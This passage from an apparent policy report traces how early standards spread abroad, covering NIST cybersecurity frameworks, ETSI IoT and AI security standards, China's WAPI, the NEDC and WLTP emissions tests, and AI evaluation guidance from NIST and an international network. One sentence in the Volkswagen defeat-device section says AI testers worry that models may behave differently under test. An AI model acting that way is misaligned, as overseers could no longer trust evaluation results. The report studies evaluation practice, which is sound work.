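NIST published its framework in 2014 for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and revised it in 2018 and 2024. The original version sorts security work into five functions: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The 2024 version adds a sixth, Govern, which covers who is responsible for security and how much risk the organisation accepts. An organisation describes what it does now under each function, decides what it wants to do, and works towards that. A hospital might find that it could restore its files after an attack but would be slow to notice an intruder.

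The NIST Cybersecurity Framework spread abroad mainly through translation and rewriting. Hebrew, Italian, Japanese and Spanish versions were available within about five years, according to Help Net Security's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework*, and NIST staff met officials from countries including Mexico, Brazil and Saudi Arabia to encourage its use. People outside NIST did some of the translating. For example, members of a Greek professional association translated the 2024 version into Greek, according to NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*.

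NIST also lists foreign adaptations, which it defines as versions that borrow substantially from the framework's language and content but add original material. Italy's national framework takes much of its content from the first American version. Israel's national method is another adaptation. Earlier Israeli methods had concentrated on identifying, protecting and recovering, and NIST's *Israeli National Cyber Directorate Success Story* (2020) credits the framework with strengthening detection and response. The account comes from the directorate and NIST, which both had reason to present the adaptation as a success, but it includes a specific example of what Israel took from the framework.

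Other claims are vaguer. *Six Functions Intertwined*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, lists Italy, Poland, Israel, Japan, Uruguay, Niger and Australia among the countries that "adapted or adopted" the first version of the framework. That phrase could cover governments that based a national policy on the framework and governments that did much less.

NIST does not certify the framework's users, so nobody can count them the way ISO counts certificates. People downloaded the framework more than half a million times in its first five years, but a download does not show that an organisation adopted it. *Cybersecurity and the NIST Framework*, a review of studies published between 2015 and 2024, found wide recognition but uneven adoption. Large organisations did well on protection and detection, while smaller ones often lacked the resources. The review also found gaps in the evidence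 about whether the framework works.

ISO and IEC have adopted the framework's structure without making it a full international standard. ISO/IEC TR 27103, a 2018 technical report, organizes existing ISO and IEC standards under the framework's five functions. ISO/IEC TS 27110, a 2021 technical specification, gives guidance on writing a framework around those functions. Unlike Britain in 1999, the United States did not need to win a vote to make its own text the international standard.

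The American NIST framework appeared 19 years after BS 7799 and still spread. It did not displace ISO/IEC 27001, for which the number of certificates rose almost fivefold between 2012 and 2024. An organisation can plan its security with the NIST framework, which refers users to the relevant ISO/IEC controls, and then have an auditor certify it to ISO/IEC 27001. The British lead therefore remained valuable but did not stop the NIST framework from spreading. Testers can similarly run two evaluation methods on one AI model.

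### The UK code for connected devices

In October 2018 the British government published a code of practice for makers of internet-connected consumer devices, such as baby monitors and smart televisions. Its first three guidelines were to avoid default passwords, give people a way to report security flaws, and keep software updated.

Britain took this code to ETSI, where the work went much faster than it had at ISO. ETSI issued a technical specification in early 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in mid-2020. It kept the code's 13 headings almost unchanged and put more detailed provisions under each. ETSI then added a separate document, TS 103 701, describing how laboratories should test a device against those provisions. According to ETSI's *Consumer IoT Security*, the test document does not cover certification schemes. Each country can therefore decide what a device must achieve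 to earn that country's label.

A 2023 presentation by Germany's federal information security agency (BSI) shows that Finland, Germany and Singapore all base their labels for consumer devices on EN 303 645. Singapore has signed mutual recognition agreements with Finland and Germany. India and Australia have written codes of practice based on the standard or its predecessor. Australia went further in 2025 and issued an identical text as an Australian standard, which is listed in the catalogue entry for ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024). This is stronger evidence of spread than an identical edition in Denmark or Poland, because national standards bodies in Europe must adopt ETSI's European standards and Australia's need not.

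EN 303 645 has a less certain future inside the EU. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes cybersecurity compulsory for most products that contain software or connect to a network. Manufacturers can show compliance most easily by following a harmonised standard, which is written for the law at the European Commission's request. ETSI considers EN 303 645 unsuitable for direct use as a harmonised standard. The Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) instead lists new standards for the European standards bodies to draft, and ETSI (2025) is working on standards for 18 product categories.

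A company that follows only EN 303 645 will therefore lack the legal benefit the new standards are meant to give. Manufacturers that sell in the EU will probably move to those standards, displacing EN 303 645 there even if few people think it is bad. Some of its content may survive in the new standards. Finland's cyber security centre, Kyberturvallisuuskeskus (2025), has already matched some of it to the Act's requirement that products arrive with secure default settings. Singapore's label does not depend on EU law, but a Singaporean manufacturer that exports to Europe may eventually have to deal with both sets of requirements.

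### The UK code for AI security

Britain used the same route for its voluntary code on the cyber security of AI, published on 31 January 2025. By April, ETSI had a technical specification with 13 principles divided into 72 more detailed ones (ETSI, 2025). The European standard, EN 304 223, followed in December. It builds on the UK code and on earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

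National standards organisations approved the text by vote, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026). Estonia's edition took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia's came out a week later. These editions show that the European system works quickly, but not that anyone in Estonia or Slovenia is using the standard. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated EU directive or regulation, so the standard is still voluntary and gives no legal benefit under the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act.

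Britain took less than a year to turn a national AI document into a European standard, while BS 7799 took nearly six years to become an international one. But the European standard covers only part of what a safety institute does. A developer can use it to protect a model from attackers, but it doesn't measure how much the model would help an attacker.

### Why WAPI lost

China had less success with WAPI, its method of securing wireless networks. In 2003 the Chinese government announced that all wireless local network equipment sold in the country would have to use it. The IEEE, an engineering association based in the United States, did not finish the rival method, 802.11i, until 2004. WAPI came first, but 802.11i extended the Wi-Fi standard that computer makers around the world already used, and WAPI was incompatible with it, as Tech Monitor reported.

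Foreign companies objected strongly because China had restricted the technology to certain Chinese firms, so a company such as Intel would have needed a local partner to use it. After talks with American officials, China agreed in 2004 not to make WAPI compulsory and took it to ISO instead. *China walks out of wireless LAN security talks* (Mannion, 2005) reports that during this first attempt, ISO moved the proposal to a slower track and the Chinese delegation left a meeting in Germany in protest.

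ISO then held fast-track ballots on both methods. In March 2006, InformationWeek reported that 86% of its voting members supported 802.11i and only 22% supported WAPI. (Members voted on each separately, so they could have approved both.) Some objected in their comments that China had developed WAPI in relative secrecy and had not disclosed some of its security algorithms. It is hard to judge a security method without seeing how it works. Members also worried that WAPI was incompatible with existing equipment. Silva and colleagues cite research by Lee and Oh that identified WAPI's higher cost as another reason it failed.

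The Chinese group behind WAPI blamed the result on the IEEE, which it accused of misleading ISO's members, and said it had 49 pieces of evidence, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. Members complained of intense lobbying during the ballot, and the IEEE had circulated detailed arguments against WAPI. But those arguments concerned real problems, and lobbying alone seems unlikely to have produced such a wide gap in the vote.

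The result shows the limits of the argument from market size. China had an enormous market and was willing to use it as leverage, but adopting WAPI meant that other countries would give up compatibility with equipment they already had. A laptop has to connect to networks wherever its owner travels. BS 7799 required much less, since a bank in Sydney could adopt it regardless of what a bank in London did. China kept promoting WAPI at home, with an industry group of 22 members that included Lenovo and Huawei.

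### The standards nobody remembers

Histories cover the British and American documents because they spread, so these cases alone can't show that publishing early helps a standard spread. A national code that was never adopted abroad is much less likely to have been studied by historians or translated into English.

This survivorship bias can make an irrelevant feature look important. Suppose 40 countries publish a security code early and four of the codes spread, while ten countries publish late and one of theirs spreads. The success rate is 10% in both groups, even though four of the five successful codes came early. Testing whether being early helps requires data on the 45 codes that didn't spread as well.

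For international standards, the obvious remedy is to compare the number of national documents submitted to ISO and IEC with the number accepted, but no such count seems to have been published. ISO's annual survey doesn't help because it covers only certificates for standards that have already succeeded.

Reported votes are a poor guide to how often proposed standards fail. BS 7799 failed in 1996 and passed in 2000, and in 2006 WAPI failed while 802.11i passed. Quality Digest describes how the draft standard for Microsoft's office document format failed a fast-track vote in 2007, then passed after further comments and a chance for countries to change their votes. Three of these six votes ended in defeat, but they drew coverage because they were disputed. Uncontroversial standards pass with little coverage, so the true failure rate is probably lower. A count of votes also leaves out documents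 that their countries never submitted.

Failed schemes are easier to find when they are part of the history of a successful standard. The same government and national standards body backed both BS 7799 and c:cure, and c:cure failed in the year that BS 7799 won its international vote. So the reputation of British security work can't explain why only one of them spread. Better explanations are cost and c:cure's requirement that other countries accept a British way of approving auditors. The scheme that METI closed in 2001 had accredited about 20 times as many companies as c:cure ever certified, but someone writing a history of ISO/IEC 27001 would have little reason to mention it.

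## Why did car emissions tests last so long, and what replaced them?

Outsiders can check a car emissions test more easily than a security certificate, because a driver who keeps fuel receipts can work out roughly how much carbon dioxide (CO2) the car produces. The United States was the first country to set strict limits on car exhaust, but more countries copied Europe's later rules. Europe kept using its test for years after researchers had shown that its CO2 results were far too low.

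### Driving on rollers

In the laboratory, a car's wheels turn a set of rollers called a dynamometer, which resists them about as much as air and tyres would on a road. A driver follows a graph of speed against time, known as a driving cycle, while instruments collect the exhaust. Staff then divide the mass of each pollutant by the distance driven to get grams per kilometre.

| Test | Duration | Distance | Average speed | Top speed |
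|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal test (FTP-75) | 31 minutes | 17.8 km | 34 km/h | 91 km/h |
| New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) | 20 minutes | 11.0 km | 34 km/h | 120 km/h |
| Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) | 30 minutes | 23.3 km | 47 km/h | 131 km/h |
| China Light-duty Vehicle Test Cycle (CLTC) | 30 minutes | 14.5 km | 29 km/h | 114 km/h |

The American duration leaves out a ten-minute pause with the engine off, and the WLTP row describes the version for most European cars.

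These differences change the result. If warming up a cold engine adds 200 grams of CO2 to a journey, that comes to 18 g/km over the NEDC's 11 km but only 9 g/km over WLTP's 23 km. WLTP's higher speeds, by contrast, raise emissions per kilometre, since air resistance is about 1.8 times as strong at 120 km/h as at 90. Cars also stood still for nearly a quarter of the NEDC, so a system that switches the engine off at stops saved more fuel in the test than it would on a motorway commute.

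According to the European Environment Agency, WLTP is meant to represent real driving and to give results that can be compared between vehicles. It is hard to do both. A fixed cycle makes comparison simple, but a manufacturer that knows every second of the cycle can design a car to do well on it.

### The first test and the most copied one

The American cycle imitates a commute in Los Angeles. Its accelerations are gentle, partly because the dynamometers of the time couldn't reproduce harder ones. In 1970 Congress required new cars to emit 90% less than the existing rules allowed, although the full limits did not take effect until 1983 (Saikawa, 2013, *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*). Japan's carmakers depended on American buyers, and Japan had comparable limits in force by 1978. Germany and Britain, also large exporters, proposed the American limits for Europe through a United Nations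 commission. France sold few cars in the United States and vetoed the proposal, so Europe set milder limits.

Sweden, Switzerland and Austria adopted the American limits and test in the 1980s but later switched to the European test. Australia made the same switch in the early 2000s. Canada, Brazil and South Korea (for petrol cars) kept the American test.

The European test could spread abroad more easily. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries choose which common vehicle regulations to apply, and must then accept one another's approvals under those regulations. A carmaker can get a model approved in Germany and sell it in every other country that applies the same rule. The agreement was mainly European until a 1995 revision opened it to the rest of the world. Japan joined in 1998 and Australia in 2000. China and India based their emissions rules on the European ones without joining.

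The United States stayed out of the agreement because it relies on government approval before sale and requires members to accept foreign approvals. Under American safety law, manufacturers certify their own cars and the government checks some of them afterwards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does approve cars' emissions before sale, but it issues its own certificates. In 1998 the United States joined a parallel UN agreement, whose members write common technical rules without having to recognise each other's approvals.

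*Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) found that the vast majority of developing countries with strict limits had followed the EU, while a few, such as Chile, mainly followed the United States. Yet the American limits in the comparison applied from 1987, and Euro 1, the first comparable European stage, only from 1992. The European rules probably caught up partly because of the UN agreement and partly because the EU tightened its limits in numbered stages. A poorer country could start with an old stage that carmakers already knew how to meet. China, for example, adopted European limits in 2000, when Europe was moving to its third stage.

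### Did trade spread the rules?

Two statistical studies tested whether Vogel's California effect holds worldwide, with countries adopting stricter emissions limits when they export cars to places that already have them.

| | Perkins and Neumayer | Saikawa |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Up to 151, all outside the EU and other rich economies | 129, rich and poor |
| Period | 1993–2008 | 1980–2000 |
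| What the study explains | Strictness, from 0 (below Euro 1) to 4 (Euro 4) | First adoption of limits at least as strict as Euro 1 or its early American and Japanese equivalents |
| Measure of export pressure | Value of car and parts exports, weighted by the strictness of each buyer's rules | Share of car exports that goes to countries with such limits |
| Coefficient (standard error) | 0.054 (0.024) across countries in 2008; 0.022 (0.004) within countries over time | 1.79 (0.71) |

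The two sets of coefficients use different units, so their sizes can't be compared. In Perkins and Neumayer's comparison for 2008, an increase of one standard deviation in export pressure was associated with 90% higher odds of having limits one stage stricter. They controlled for income and the number of cars on the road. Foreign investment in a country's car industry was also associated with stricter limits in 2008, but not in the comparison over time, for which the investment data had many gaps.

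Saikawa's coefficient implies that when the share of exports going to regulated markets rises by ten percentage points, the odds of adopting limits in a given year rise by about 20%. This is a modest change, because a country without limits had only about a 1% chance of adopting them in any year. Countries with a weak position in the export market were also more likely to adopt limits, perhaps because their carmakers wanted to show they could build cleaner cars. Among developing countries alone, both results were significant only at the 10% level.

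Franckx, reviewing this research, called the evidence relatively strong, but it only shows an association. A government that wants an export industry may tighten its rules first and find foreign buyers later, and lagging the export data by a year only partly addresses this reverse causation.

Both studies also measured limits rather than driving cycles. But a limit of 0.15 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre is well defined only if the driving cycle is specified, so a country that copies a European limit has good reason to copy the European test too. For car emissions, the limits probably helped spread the test to other countries.

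### A test that drifted away from the road

Since 2012, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, has compared official CO2 figures with fuel records from ordinary drivers. Its *From Laboratory to Road* (2019) combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million vehicles in eight European countries. It found that new cars emitted about 8% more than their official figures in 2001 and 39% more in 2017. The newer *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) puts the gap at 4% in 2001 and about 37% at its peak in 2016. Its data come from one German website, Spritmonitor.de, where drivers log their fuel and mileage.

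Over the same period, the official average emissions of new European cars fell from 170 to 119 g/km, a 30% decline. If emissions on the road were 8% above the official figure at the start and 39% above it at the end, they would have fallen from about 184 to 165 g/km, a decline of only 10%. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy 'gap' stabilising* likewise reports that the growing gap cancelled two-thirds of the official improvement.

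The urban part of the NEDC dates from 1970, when regulators were worried about poisonous exhaust gases. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) pointed out that the test was not originally meant to measure CO2 or fuel consumption. In 2009 the EU adopted CO2 limits for each manufacturer's average new car, and many governments taxed cars by their official CO2 figures, which made a low test result worth a lot of money.

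Manufacturers could legally get a low CO2 figure in several ways. Before the laboratory test, engineers let a car coast to a stop on a track to work out how much resistance the rollers should apply. For this test, they could choose a light version of the car, tyres that rolled easily and a very smooth track. In the laboratory, they could start with a full battery, so that the engine did less work to charge it, and run the test at the warm end of the permitted temperature range. Air conditioning stayed off. The rules also let a manufacturer declare a CO2 figure up to 4% below the one it had measured.

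Small advantages like these compound. Five that each lower the result by 4% would together lower it by 18%, and the car would then emit 23% more on the road than its official figure, even if people drove it just as it was driven in the test.

The gap between official and real-world figures cost governments and drivers money. The ICCT estimated in 2014 that Germany could be losing well over €240 million a year in ownership tax on a single year's new cars. British drivers were spending about £350 a year more on fuel than the official figures implied, according to ICCT estimates reported in Auto Express.

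Replacing the test was awkward because taxes and CO2 targets depended on its results. A more realistic test would have immediately raised tax bills and tightened every manufacturer's CO2 target, without any change to the cars. If one manufacturer had given up the legal tricks on its own, its cars would have looked worse than its rivals'. That part of the problem fits the definition of lock-in. But carmakers as a group benefited from low official figures, so some probably wouldn't have wanted a stricter test even if all of them had switched together.

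### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

The Volkswagen scandal involved a different pollutant and an illegal method. ICCT commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments, and the results came out in May 2014. Of the two Volkswagens, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed on the dynamometer, so a faulty engine or a badly calibrated instrument was an unlikely explanation.

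Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but Californian regulators found that emissions were still too high. They then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen explained the excess. Volkswagen admitted the cause in early September 2015, and the EPA made it public on 18 September. The cars contained a "defeat device", software that used signals such as steering movement, speed and air pressure to detect a test. It ran the full emissions controls during the test and reduced them on the road. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

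Software can easily recognise a published test cycle, partly because a car on rollers speeds up and slows down without anyone turning the steering wheel. Repeating the laboratory test more carefully wouldn't have exposed the Volkswagens, because their emissions really were low in the laboratory. AI testers similarly worry that models may behave differently under test.

### The new test and the old targets

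The UN adopted WLTP in March 2014, after a UN group had spent years developing it from driving data collected in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The test came into effect "following the Dieselgate scandal", according to CarAdvice's *Real-world emissions 20 per cent higher than test results claim*, but the scandal did not prompt its development. WLTP uses a longer and faster cycle, takes account of the extra weight of optional equipment, and has stricter rules on tyres, batteries and the coasting test.

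The EU required the WLTP for new models from September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024) used a conversion factor of 1.21 to compare results from the two tests, so a car rated at 120 g/km under the NEDC would get about 145 g/km under the WLTP.

The legal targets needed a more careful conversion. Until 2020, regulators used simulation software to translate each WLTP result back into an NEDC figure, and judged manufacturers on that. They then calculated a new target for each manufacturer from its 2020 averages:

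WLTP target = WLTP average × (NEDC target ÷ NEDC average)

A manufacturer with an NEDC target of 95 g/km and an NEDC average of 100 g/km would be about 5% above its target. If the same cars averaged 120 g/km under WLTP, its new target would be 120 × 95 ÷ 100, or 114 g/km, so it would still be about 5% above its target.

This protected manufacturers from a sudden tightening but gave them a reason to report high WLTP figures in 2020. An average of 126 would have raised the target to almost 120 g/km and made later reductions easier. In 2018 the European Commission found that manufacturers were declaring higher WLTP figures than they had measured, and it changed the rules to base the conversion on measured values.

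The EU also began to test cars on the road. In a Real Driving Emissions test, a car carries portable instruments through ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, on urban, rural and motorway roads. No two drives are identical, so software cannot recognise the test by looking for a known cycle. National governments approved the first part of this procedure in May 2015, four months before the Volkswagen disclosure. In October, a month after the disclosure, they agreed that cars could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. The EU has since reduced that allowance to 1.1 times.

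The road test has no CO2 limit. Peter Mock of ICCT called for one in 2017, warning in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) that the WLTP lab test would roughly halve the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions but contained new loopholes. The EU instead required new cars to carry fuel consumption meters from 2021.

### Is the gap reopening?

WLTP did at least as well as Mock expected. Díaz and colleagues found that, for cars registered in 2018, Spritmonitor drivers exceeded the NEDC figures by 30% but the WLTP figures by only about 8%. The WLTP gap grew to 12% by 2023, an average of 0.8 percentage points a year, and seems to have levelled off in 2024. Under the NEDC, the gap grew by an average of 2.2 points a year between 2001 and 2016.

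The carmakers' association, ACEA, had objected to an earlier ICCT estimate based on the same website. In Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, it called the data "not fully representative" and said the on-board meters were the only official source. The meters have since shown a larger gap. Using meter data from almost 8 million cars, Díaz and colleagues found that petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars emitted 18% more than their official figures in 2021 and 19% more in 2023. One likely reason the meters show a larger gap is that the website mostly attracts private owners, while company cars tend to have larger gaps. The rise between 2021 and 2023 is less certain than the overall size of the gap, because the 2023 data cover only 13% of that year's registrations and may include too many expensive models.

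Dutch fuel-card records show a somewhat different pattern. The research organisation TNO (2025) found that the gap fell between 2018 and 2022 before rising again.

Plug-in hybrids are a much bigger problem. These cars have a battery that owners can charge from the mains and an engine for when the battery runs down. Their official CO2 figure depends on the utility factor, the share of driving that regulators assume takes place mainly on battery power. Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 150 g/km on its engine. With a utility factor of 84%, its official figure is 24 g/km. If its owner drives only 30% of the distance on the battery, it actually emits 105 g/km on average.

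On average, plug-in hybrids emitted 265% more than their official figures in 2021 and 401% more, or about five times as much, in 2023. The campaign group Transport & Environment put the ratio at six for cars registered in 2024 (*Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*). They averaged 145 g/km on the road, only 14% less than conventional cars.

The EU lowered the utility factors in 2025 and planned to lower them again on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed keeping the 2025 values until 2030, as Jutarnji list's *Europska unija objavila važnu promjenu oko plug-in hibrida* (2026) reported. Potter reported in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* that the Commission wanted "to maintain continuity and consistency" and reduce paperwork for manufacturers. Those reasons concern switching costs, but manufacturers had also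 lobbied against the update because it would have made their CO2 targets harder to meet. Regulators have better data than they ever had under the NEDC, but for another three years they may keep using figures that the data contradict.

### China and India choose differently

Despite its name, WLTP is not a uniform worldwide standard. The United States did not adopt it, and Japan left out the fastest part of the cycle. China, which had used the NEDC, adopted the WLTP cycle for petrol cars. But it published its own cycle in 2019 and has used that to rate electric cars since 2021. The Chinese cycle is much slower, at an average of 29 km/h, which suits congested cities. It also gives electric cars a longer official range, because they use less energy at low speeds.

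India has used a version of the NEDC with the top speed cut to 90 km/h. In 2025 its government proposed moving to WLTP from April 2027. China's market is large enough to make foreign manufacturers run an extra test, while India's carmakers would gain from a test that other countries already use. Both countries had copied the NEDC, but this did not commit them to adopting its successor, WLTP.

### Why the NEDC ended and the American test did not

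Independent measurements made the NEDC's faults hard to deny, but they did not end it on their own. The gap kept growing for four years after ICCT's first report. Volkswagen's disclosure made it harder for carmakers to ask for trust or delay, though they still won a generous allowance from governments a month later. The existence of WLTP mattered a great deal, because regulators would otherwise have had to begin years of technical work while public attention faded. Converting the old targets then removed one of the carmakers' best reasons to resist.

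The American test is older than the complete NEDC and has outlasted it. The federal fuel economy law still requires the EPA to test cars with the procedures it used for the 1975 model year, or with ones that give comparable results. Changing the procedures substantially would take an act of Congress. The EPA has instead corrected the figures that buyers see, by basing window labels since the 2008 model year on additional tests with faster driving, air conditioning and cold weather. Manufacturers' fleet averages still depend on the old procedures.

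American regulators also check cars that are already on the road. In Brave New Europe's *ICCT*, the ICCT's Uwe Tietge gave this as a reason the American gap grew more slowly. He described the consumer figures as a very accurate picture of average fuel consumption. Better labels may have helped the old test survive, since drivers had less reason to complain about a number they no longer saw.

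## Which early AI evaluation practices have been copied abroad?

Foreign testers and governments have copied several early AI evaluation practices, but mostly only in part. Britain's Inspect software has the clearest record of use abroad, and the Network's first joint guidance took much of its structure from an American draft guide. A private company published the first written policy on which AI capabilities call for extra protection, and that practice has gone further into law than the others.

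The table grades the strongest evidence for each practice. "Reference" means a foreign document names the practice, "use" means people abroad have carried it out, and "resemblance" means a foreign document shares its features without naming it.

| Practice | First published | Taken up abroad by | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | US, January 2023 | Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Reference |
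| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | US, January 2026 | The Network | Reference, with a matching structure |
| Inspect | UK, May 2024 | Testers in the US and Canada | Use |
| Moonshot | Singapore, May 2024 | The Network | Reference |
| Joint tests | US, UK and Singapore, November 2024 | Other Network members | Use |
| Company safety policies | Anthropic (US), September 2023 | Foreign companies, the UK, the EU | Use by companies, resemblance in EU rules |

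### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary advice for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the setting in which a system will operate, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response to identified risks. Organisations choose their own tests and pass marks, as they do under NIST's cybersecurity framework. Other countries can therefore copy the AI framework's categories and vocabulary, but it contains little testing protocol for them to adopt.

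Most of the evidence of foreign interest consists of crosswalks, tables that match the parts of one framework to those of another. Singapore's was an early one, but Singapore had already launched its own testing framework and toolkit, AI Verify, in 2022, according to Bird & Bird's *AI as a digital asset*, so it was not simply following the United States. The two frameworks also divide the subject differently. In the crosswalk, NIST (2023) matched the first item under Govern, on having risk policies in place, with AI Verify checks under nine headings, including transparency, security and fairness.

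IMDA, the Singaporean agency behind AI Verify, wanted the crosswalk to reduce what companies spend on meeting several sets of requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* points out that a company that has adopted one framework can use the table to help meet the other's criteria. The crosswalk was the first joint mapping that either government had completed with another government, according to *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. In May 2025, NIST added a second crosswalk, which covers generative AI (NIST, 2025). Crosswalks make it cheaper to use both frameworks, so they give Singapore less reason to abandon its own.

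Japan went a little further. It published its AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024. Japan AISI (2025) lists a crosswalk of terms published on 30 April, a Japanese translation of the American framework in July, and a crosswalk of concepts in September.

The concepts table, NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, covers 39 topics and marks 33 of them "No differences noted". The two documents are probably less alike than this suggests, because all 39 topics come from NIST's playbook, so a subject found only in the Japanese guidelines would not appear. According to a footnote, the phrase means that nobody identified a major conceptual difference, though differences may still exist. Testing and evaluation is one of the 33, although the table lists 21 American items and nine Japanese passages for it.

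Adversarial attacks are one of the six topics with a recorded difference, where NIST put more emphasis on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Japan's institute published a guide to red teaming a week after the crosswalk. That was too soon for the guide to be a response, although Japanese officials had been comparing the two texts since at least April.

Even identical wording doesn't always show that another country copied the United States. NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, a table of terms, gives the American definition of reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure". NIST took this definition from a 2022 ISO/IEC document, and another country could have done the same.

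Foreign bodies did much of this work themselves. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* credits Japan's institute, IMDA and the Korean standards organisation TTA with supplying crosswalks. They evidently thought companies in their countries would need to deal with the American framework. But a crosswalk doesn't show that any company in those countries has followed it. NIST also does not endorse the foreign frameworks on its list.

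### What the Network took from NIST's draft

NIST AI 800-2, released as a draft on 30 January 2026, is much closer to a protocol. It covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and marks the answers. NIST divided the work into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its own guidance in July. Its six main parts follow the practices in NIST's first two stages in order:

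| NIST draft | The Network's guidance |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Define objectives | Kept |
| 1.2 Select benchmarks | Kept |
| 2.1 Design the protocol | Kept, with a long separate part on capability elicitation |
| 2.2 Write the code | Kept |
| 2.3 Run the evaluation and track results | Kept |
| 2.4 Debug | Kept |
| 3.1 Analyse the results statistically | No separate part, but some advice on uncertainty under debugging |
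| 3.2 Share details and data | No separate part |
| 3.3 Report qualified claims | No separate part |

NIST's draft has four principles for designing a protocol. The Network adopted three under the same names: comparability, external validity and cost control. It replaced the name of the fourth, performance optimisation, with UK AISI's term, capability elicitation. It covers this principle at greater length and refers readers to UK AISI's protocol for more detail.

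The Network recommends splitting the test items into three sets. Evaluators explore with two to five items, use 70–80% to refine their prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, a tester might explore with four, refine on 150 and score the model on 46. The smaller final set makes the score less precise. For a model that answers about half the questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 46 questions and 7 points with all 200. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says a very large benchmark would not need such a large share for refinement.

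These percentages are arbitrary enough to help trace later copying. A foreign guide with the same three sets and percentages would probably have drawn on this one.

The Network also cited a Singaporean source, IMDA's *Starter Kit* for testing AI applications, on matters such as the number of trials and the choice of automated graders. Its members therefore combined an American structure with British advice on elicitation and Singaporean advice on applications.

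They left out the interpretation of results and detailed advice on testing agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out several steps on their own. For advice on agents, they referred readers to the NIST draft and other sources. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next guidance.

The Network borrowed from a draft that was still open to revision. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to add reliability as a fifth design principle. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had barely improved.

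An average score can hide how unreliable a model is. Suppose one model always completes the same 70% of tasks, while another has a 70% chance of completing any task each time it tries. Both score 70% on average, but the second model would complete a particular task five times in a row only about 17% of the time. The Network recommends several trials for each item, which would help reveal the difference, but it did not make reliability a design principle.

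### Did the Network copy NIST or help write the draft?

The dates make it hard to treat this as simply one country publishing and others copying. The American testing center hosted the Network's talks in San Diego in December 2025, before NIST published its draft on 30 January. The Network published its points of agreement on 13 February.

NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that this consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including the draft. That may well be right, but NIST also described its work in the Network as a way to promote American values and interests, so it had reason to emphasise its own part. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the same agreement without mentioning the draft. American officials could have brought their ideas to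 San Diego, picked up ideas there for the final weeks of drafting, or done both.

The July guidance is better evidence of American influence because it refers to AI 800-2 about ten times, often as a source of more detail. These references are not simply the United States citing itself, since Britain was coordinating the Network that year.

In February, members agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work differently in each, but the July guidance gives no practical advice on this. Members also failed to agree in February on how flexible report templates should be, which may help explain why the July guidance has no counterpart to NIST's reporting stage.

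Other members have since taken up some of the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, and France's wrote about what to do first when money and time are short. Canada's wrote about what evaluators should publish, and favoured openness except for details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil a test. If the Network bases its next guidance on these papers, it will draw on several first movers, each with a different specialty.

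A newer American draft offers another test of whether NIST's methods spread. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced NIST SP 2400-801 on 24 November, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027. Human uplift is how much access to AI improves people's performance. For example, a researcher might randomly give half the volunteers an AI model and the other half only an internet search engine. If 40% of the AI group and 25% of the other group completed a task, the uplift would be 15 percentage points.

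The Network left uplift studies out of its July guidance and referred readers to advice from RAND, an American research organisation. If the Network covers these studies later, readers can check whether it still follows RAND's advice or switches to NIST's.

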